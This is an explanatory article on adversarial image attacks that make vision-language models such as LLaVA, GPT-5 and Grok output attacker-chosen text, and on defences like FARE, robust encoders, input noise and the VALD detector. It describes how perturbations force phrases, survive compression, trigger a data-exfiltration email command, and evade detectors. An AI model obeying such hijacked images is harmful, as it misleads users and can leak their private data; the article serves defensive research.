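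Short stock answers worked better. When the attack aimed to make the model answer science questions with "None of the above", GPT-5 did so for 58% of images, with an average similarity of 0.576. These figures are nearly equal, which suggests that most successes were close to exact. Altered images can therefore force some short phrases on some closed models at 16/255. None of these experiments forced a working link on a closed model, or any exact text at 1/255.

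### Resizing and compression

Jia and colleagues tested how much image processing weakens their attack on six commercial models, using 100 image pairs per model and a budget of 16/255. Without processing, the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time on average. JPEG compression at a quality setting of 75 lowered this only to 80.3%, and cutting each colour channel from 256 shades to 16 lowered it to 77.8%. A median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, had more effect, but the attack still succeeded 60.5% of the time.

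Resizing has been tested less directly. The ETH team reports that a screenshot of any image in its paper is enough to mislead reverse image search, which finds pictures similar to one the user supplies. Closed models also prepare pictures in ways that attackers can't inspect, yet images transferred from other models still work on them.

Forced text may be more fragile. Bailey and colleagues report that the hijacks that withstood heavy JPEG compression were large, visible patches covering about half the picture or more. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar did not require their images to survive compression or rescaling, so their perturbation budgets show how much an image must change to fool a model that receives the file intact. None of these studies shows an image with a 1/255 perturbation forcing an exact sentence after an ordinary website has recompressed it.

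### Would people act on the answer?

Schlarmann and Hein reason that users trust a model because its descriptions of ordinary pictures are usually right. That is plausible, but neither they nor the ETH team tested it on people. The ETH examples show how an answer can expose the attack. When Grok recommended a worn-out pair of unbranded shoes, it praised their "Air Jordan styling". When asked an open question about a doctored picture of a box of the painkiller Tylenol, it discussed Roaccutane by name. An instruction to answer in one sentence removed the clue, but an outside attacker usually can't add that instruction to a user's question.

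Checking the model's answer with another tool may not reveal the error. Google's reverse image search returned results about Elon Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump, so it would seem to independently confirm the model's mistake.

A blind user has less chance of noticing a mismatch between the picture and the model's description, and for that user the perturbation needn't be invisible. The attacker does need to control the picture, which is easy for an image on a website or in a message but much harder for a photograph that the user has just taken of their own kitchen. Automated news writing has a similar weakness if no editor compares the text with the picture. Causing the model to misread the photograph is then enough to produce a fluent story about an event it doesn't show.

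Whether users believe a model's output matters least when software acts on it without asking them. Bailey and colleagues made LLaVA respond with a correctly formatted command to email the user's text to an attacker, succeeding 80% of the time with pixel changes limited to 4/255. The assistant that would carry out the command was hypothetical, but a real one with access to email could leak private data before its user had read anything.

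### Simpler ways to cheat

Security researchers have long objected that criminals don't need adversarial images. A fraudster can email a phishing link, and a propagandist can write a false caption under a real photograph. The ETH team accepts that simpler methods were often good enough against earlier systems, but argues that attacks on vision-language models can deceive users because the changes to the image are invisible. The user sees an ordinary picture, asks a trusted model about it and has no sign that the model is responding to something else.

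Adversarial images are a plausible way to mislead people who consult a model to check what they see. A liar can caption a moon landing photograph "fake", but an apparently neutral assistant that agrees is more useful to them. A dishonest seller benefits in the same way from a shopping assistant's recommendation. The images are less useful for delivering malicious links, because an attacker who can send someone a picture can usually send a link too, and the adversarial version takes much more work to produce an answer that may look out of place.

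The ETH paper discusses what platforms should do if such attacks "start appearing in the wild", so in May 2026 the researchers still saw criminal use as a future possibility. They had reported their findings to xAI, which runs Grok, in February and received no response. Real cases would be hard to recognise, because a victim who noticed a wrong answer would probably assume it was an ordinary AI mistake.

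## Can models be protected against these images?

A year after the original attack, Schlarmann and colleagues proposed replacing the model's vision encoder. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, an attacker's small changes to a picture produce very different features from those of the clean picture. Their method, FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), trains the encoder further until the two pictures produce nearly the same features.

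### Retraining the vision encoder

FARE is a form of adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked images so that it learns to resist them. For each training image x, it tries to make this loss small:

L(φ, x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x)‖², over all images z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here φ is the new encoder and φ_orig is the original one, which stays fixed. Ten steps of PGD are used to search for the permitted image z whose features lie furthest from the original features of x. Training then adjusts φ to bring the features of z closer to those of x. This requires no captions or labels. Schlarmann and colleagues trained for two passes over ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP.

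The clean image is one of the permitted images z, so if the loss is close to zero, the new encoder must also give the clean image nearly its original features. The rest of the model was trained to use those features, so an operator can swap in the new encoder without retraining the rest.

An older method, TeCoA, lacks this property. It trains the encoder to match attacked images with the right ImageNet class names, but does not keep the features close to their original values. When both methods were trained at 4/255, LLaVA's CIDEr score on clean COCO photographs was 88.3 with TeCoA's encoder and 102.4 with FARE's.

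Schlarmann and colleagues tested FARE against text-forcing attacks by trying to make LLaVA-1.5 write six target texts, including two with links, using 25 images for each text. They ran each attack for 10,000 iterations because shorter attacks had made the danger look smaller than it was. At 2/255, attacks with 500 iterations succeeded against the ordinary model only 59.3% of the time. The table gives the share of the 150 attacks that produced the exact target text.

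| Vision encoder | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100% | 100% |
| FARE trained at 2/255 | 0% | 2% |
| FARE trained at 4/255 | 0% | 0% |

This is a large improvement, but 150 failures don't rule out a low success rate. An attack that worked on 2% of pictures would still fail on all 150 in about one of every 20 such tests, and an attacker can try many pictures.

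The protection makes the model somewhat worse on unaltered images. With the encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA's score on clean COCO photographs fell from 115.5 to 102.4, and its accuracy on TextVQA, a test of questions about text in images, fell from 37.1% to 27.6%. It also became more likely to report objects that weren't there. Training at 2/255 reduces performance less, with a clean COCO score of 109.9, but leaves the model easier to attack.

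### Wrong captions without the attacker's text

FARE protects less well against untargeted attacks. At 4/255, these attacks cut LLaVA's COCO score to 3.1 in the ordinary model and to 40.9 with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, which is still a loss of more than half.

Some attacks that failed to force the attacker's text still made the description wrong. In one example, the attacker altered a photograph of a skier in a red jacket to make LLaVA tell users to sell their stocks. With FARE, LLaVA instead wrote "A man is standing in front of a computer screen," which would have misled a blind user.

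FARE does much better against images made for a model with the ordinary encoder. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA have different language components but share CLIP ViT-L/14, so an attacker can use one to prepare images for the other. Schlarmann and colleagues tested this with untargeted attacks at 4/255. Images made against OpenFlamingo cut LLaVA's COCO score from 115.5 to 25.5, and images made against LLaVA cut OpenFlamingo's from 79.7 to 8.3. With FARE as the encoder, LLaVA scored 108.8 and OpenFlamingo scored 75.7, about as well as on clean images.

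These results show that a wrong description can transfer through a shared encoder, but they don't show that an exact sentence can. They also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the replacement. FARE's weights are public, so an attacker who learns that a service uses FARE can prepare images against it directly.

### Are stealthy attacks "no longer possible"?

Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that stealthy attacks by third parties are "no longer possible" once FARE replaces the original encoder, but their evidence only covers perturbations up to 4/255. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested perturbations up to 8/255, twice the budget used in FARE's training. They ran 10,000 iterations on 25 COCO images with three target texts: a link, an insult and a request to reset a password. At 8/255, the attacks on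 FARE largely succeeded again.

They also describe FARE as only partially resistant at 4/255, whereas no attack of that size succeeded in the 2024 test. One possible reason is that they retrained FARE for images of 336 by 336 pixels instead of 224 by 224, which gives the attacker more than twice as many values to adjust.

FARE appears to stop most attempts to force a chosen output when the perturbation is hardest to see, so attackers must risk using more visible changes. Viewers who have been warned catch most images perturbed at 8/255, but many ordinary users would probably miss the change, so it is too strong to say that these attacks are "no longer possible".

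How strong a defence appears depends on the choice of attack as much as on the budget. Schlarmann and colleagues compared the single attack from 2023 with an ensemble, which starts with quick attacks against several correct captions and runs a slow one only on the images where those fail. At 4/255, OpenFlamingo with FARE scored 55.6 on COCO under the single attack but only 21.7 under the ensemble. The ensemble also took less time, 40 minutes on average instead of about five hours.

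### Encoders trained on attacked images from the start

FARE's main convenience is that its features stay close to those of the original CLIP. Malik and colleagues argue that this constraint leaves the training little freedom to find more robust features. They instead used encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially on image-text pairs collected from the web. These encoders don't reproduce CLIP's features, so Malik and colleagues had to train LLaVA's connecting layer and language component to work with them.

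The table gives LLaVA's CIDEr scores on COCO, with untargeted attacks at 8/255.

| Vision encoder | Clean images | Single attack | Ensemble attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 121.30 | 6.34 | 1.63 |
| FARE trained at 4/255 | 108.69 | 48.55 | 17.91 |
| Web-trained encoder, same size as CLIP | 120.31 | 80.96 | 53.14 |
| Larger web-trained encoder | 122.66 | 87.79 | 57.23 |

The web-trained encoders are much more robust than FARE, with almost no loss in caption quality on clean COCO images. Size explains little of the gain, since the encoder that matches CLIP's size still scores three times as high as FARE under the ensemble attack. According to Malik and colleagues, models built on that encoder also suppress text-forcing attacks at a perturbation size of 8/255.

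The web-trained encoders learned from far more attacked images than FARE did, so the comparison doesn't prove that staying close to CLIP limits FARE. Training on images paired with text also seems to help. An encoder trained adversarially only on ImageNet scored 77.31 on clean images and 11.34 under the ensemble attack, worse than FARE on both, although it was also a smaller model.

Even the best encoder loses more than half its COCO score under the ensemble attack, so an attacker who only wants a wrong caption can still do considerable damage with perturbations of 8/255.

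### Why the encoder has to come first

Another approach is to keep the ordinary encoder fixed and train the rest of the model to answer correctly when images have been attacked. Malik and colleagues tried this by attacking LLaVA during its instruction training, the stage that teaches it to follow requests. They trained only the connecting layer and the language component.

With ordinary CLIP, this lowered the model's average captioning score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8 and its average accuracy on questions from 54.5% to 36.5%. Both were zero under the ensemble attack at 8/255. Malik and colleagues conclude that the training disrupts the link between pictures and language when the visual features are fragile.

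Measurements in the FARE paper suggest how this happens. At 4/255, an attack moved ordinary CLIP's features by a mean squared distance of 903.8, compared with 81.9 for FARE. If the features of an attacked image of a horse no longer resemble those of a horse, the language component has little information to produce the right caption. Training it to answer "horse" anyway may teach it to rely less on the features, which would also make it less accurate on clean images.

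The same training helped when it started from the web-trained encoder. Under the ensemble attack, the average captioning score rose from 41.6 to 43.5, and question-answering accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.2%. On clean images, the captioning score fell from 96.1 to 92.1, and accuracy fell from 51.9% to 49.4%. Letting the encoder change during this stage reduced the captioning score under attack to 35.1. Most of the protection therefore comes from the encoder, and the later training adds a little.

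### Noise and warnings

Some defences change the model's input rather than the model. The simplest is to add random noise to every picture before the model processes it. An attacker tunes the perturbation to exact pixel values, and noise disturbs that tuning while leaving the picture recognisable.

Malik and colleagues measured this effect in LLaVA's visual features. Without noise, the features of attacked images had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to those of the clean originals, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Strong noise raised this to 0.71. Noise changed the features of clean images much less, so the model kept most of its performance on them. Under untargeted attack, noise raised the ordinary model's performance from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders.

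Noise also helped when the attacker knew about it. Malik and colleagues let the attack average its loss over many noisy versions of each image, covering the range of noise the defender would use. The attacker still didn't know the exact noise the defender would add. Malik and colleagues caution that noise does not protect against attackers with full knowledge of the defence, and recommend it only where the attacker lacks that knowledge.

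Changing the prompt helped much less. Malik and colleagues told the model that the image might be, or certainly was, adversarially perturbed. They also tried putting random characters or sentences before the request. These changes had looked promising against a single attack, but they barely helped the ordinary model against the ensemble attack, since a prompt can't restore information that the image features have lost. They helped more when the model already had a robust encoder.

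### Detecting attacked images

A detector can use the same fragility to decide which pictures need special treatment. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) makes ten altered copies of each picture by cropping it, blurring it, compressing it or masking some of its pixels. If the vision encoder produces similar features for the copies and the original, the model answers as usual. Otherwise, the model captions all eleven pictures, and a second check compares the captions. If the captions disagree too much, a separate language model combines the details that most of them share into a new caption.

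In tests on three small open models, VALD caught between 91.2% and 99.9% of attacked images, depending on the model and the attack, and wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of clean ones. The three attacks tested steer the description towards content chosen by the attacker. For LLaVA, an image that passed the first check took 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds without a defence. The full procedure took 22.9 seconds.

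If one picture in 1,000 is an attack, a 4% false-alarm rate produces about 40 false alarms for every attacked picture. This is acceptable for VALD because a false alarm usually only causes a delay. A service that blocked every flagged picture would mostly block innocent users.

VALD also restored captions better than FARE. Kadvil and colleagues scored captions by how close their meaning was to that of human captions, and LLaVA scored 0.722 on clean images. Under one attack at 16/255, it scored 0.268 without a defence, 0.570 with FARE and 0.716 with VALD. FARE was at a disadvantage because its training covered changes of only up to 4/255. At 8/255, VALD still scored higher, with 0.726 to FARE's 0.617.

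These tests don't include the attack that Schlarmann and Hein demonstrated. None of the three attacks forces an exact string, and the smallest reported budget is 8/255, so the tests don't show whether VALD would catch an image that forces specific text at 1/255. Kadvil and colleagues also didn't optimise any attack against the detector.

M-Attack, one of the three attacks, crops the image while optimising it. When the defence used only cropped copies, LLaVA scored 0.359 against M-Attack, almost the same as with no defence (0.360). The full mixture of changes raised the score to 0.673, but an attacker who prepared for the whole mixture might reduce that protection too.

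Another detector performed much worse against such an attacker. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) compare each picture with a fixed set of general text descriptions and train a small network to recognise unusual patterns in the similarities. They report ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked image more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 50%. In standard tests on two image collections, the detector scored at least 95%. When the attack also targeted the detector, the detector averaged 79.3% and 83.8%. They tested CLIP as an image classifier, so the figures don't carry over directly to captioning.

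### Who can use these defences

All of these experiments used open models. Someone who runs a service on LLaVA can download a robust encoder, but only the developer of a closed model could replace its encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest that FARE would also work on models whose developers trained the encoder together with the rest of the model, if it were applied after that training, but they did not test this.

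A user can still process a picture before uploading it, but light processing may not be enough, since moderate JPEG compression barely weakened Jia and colleagues' attack on commercial models. A more promising check is to ask the model about several cropped, blurred and heavily compressed copies and compare the answers, much as VALD does. This doesn't require access to the model's weights, but checking ten copies and the original would take eleven queries. The check would also miss an error that persists in most of the copies, because those answers would agree.
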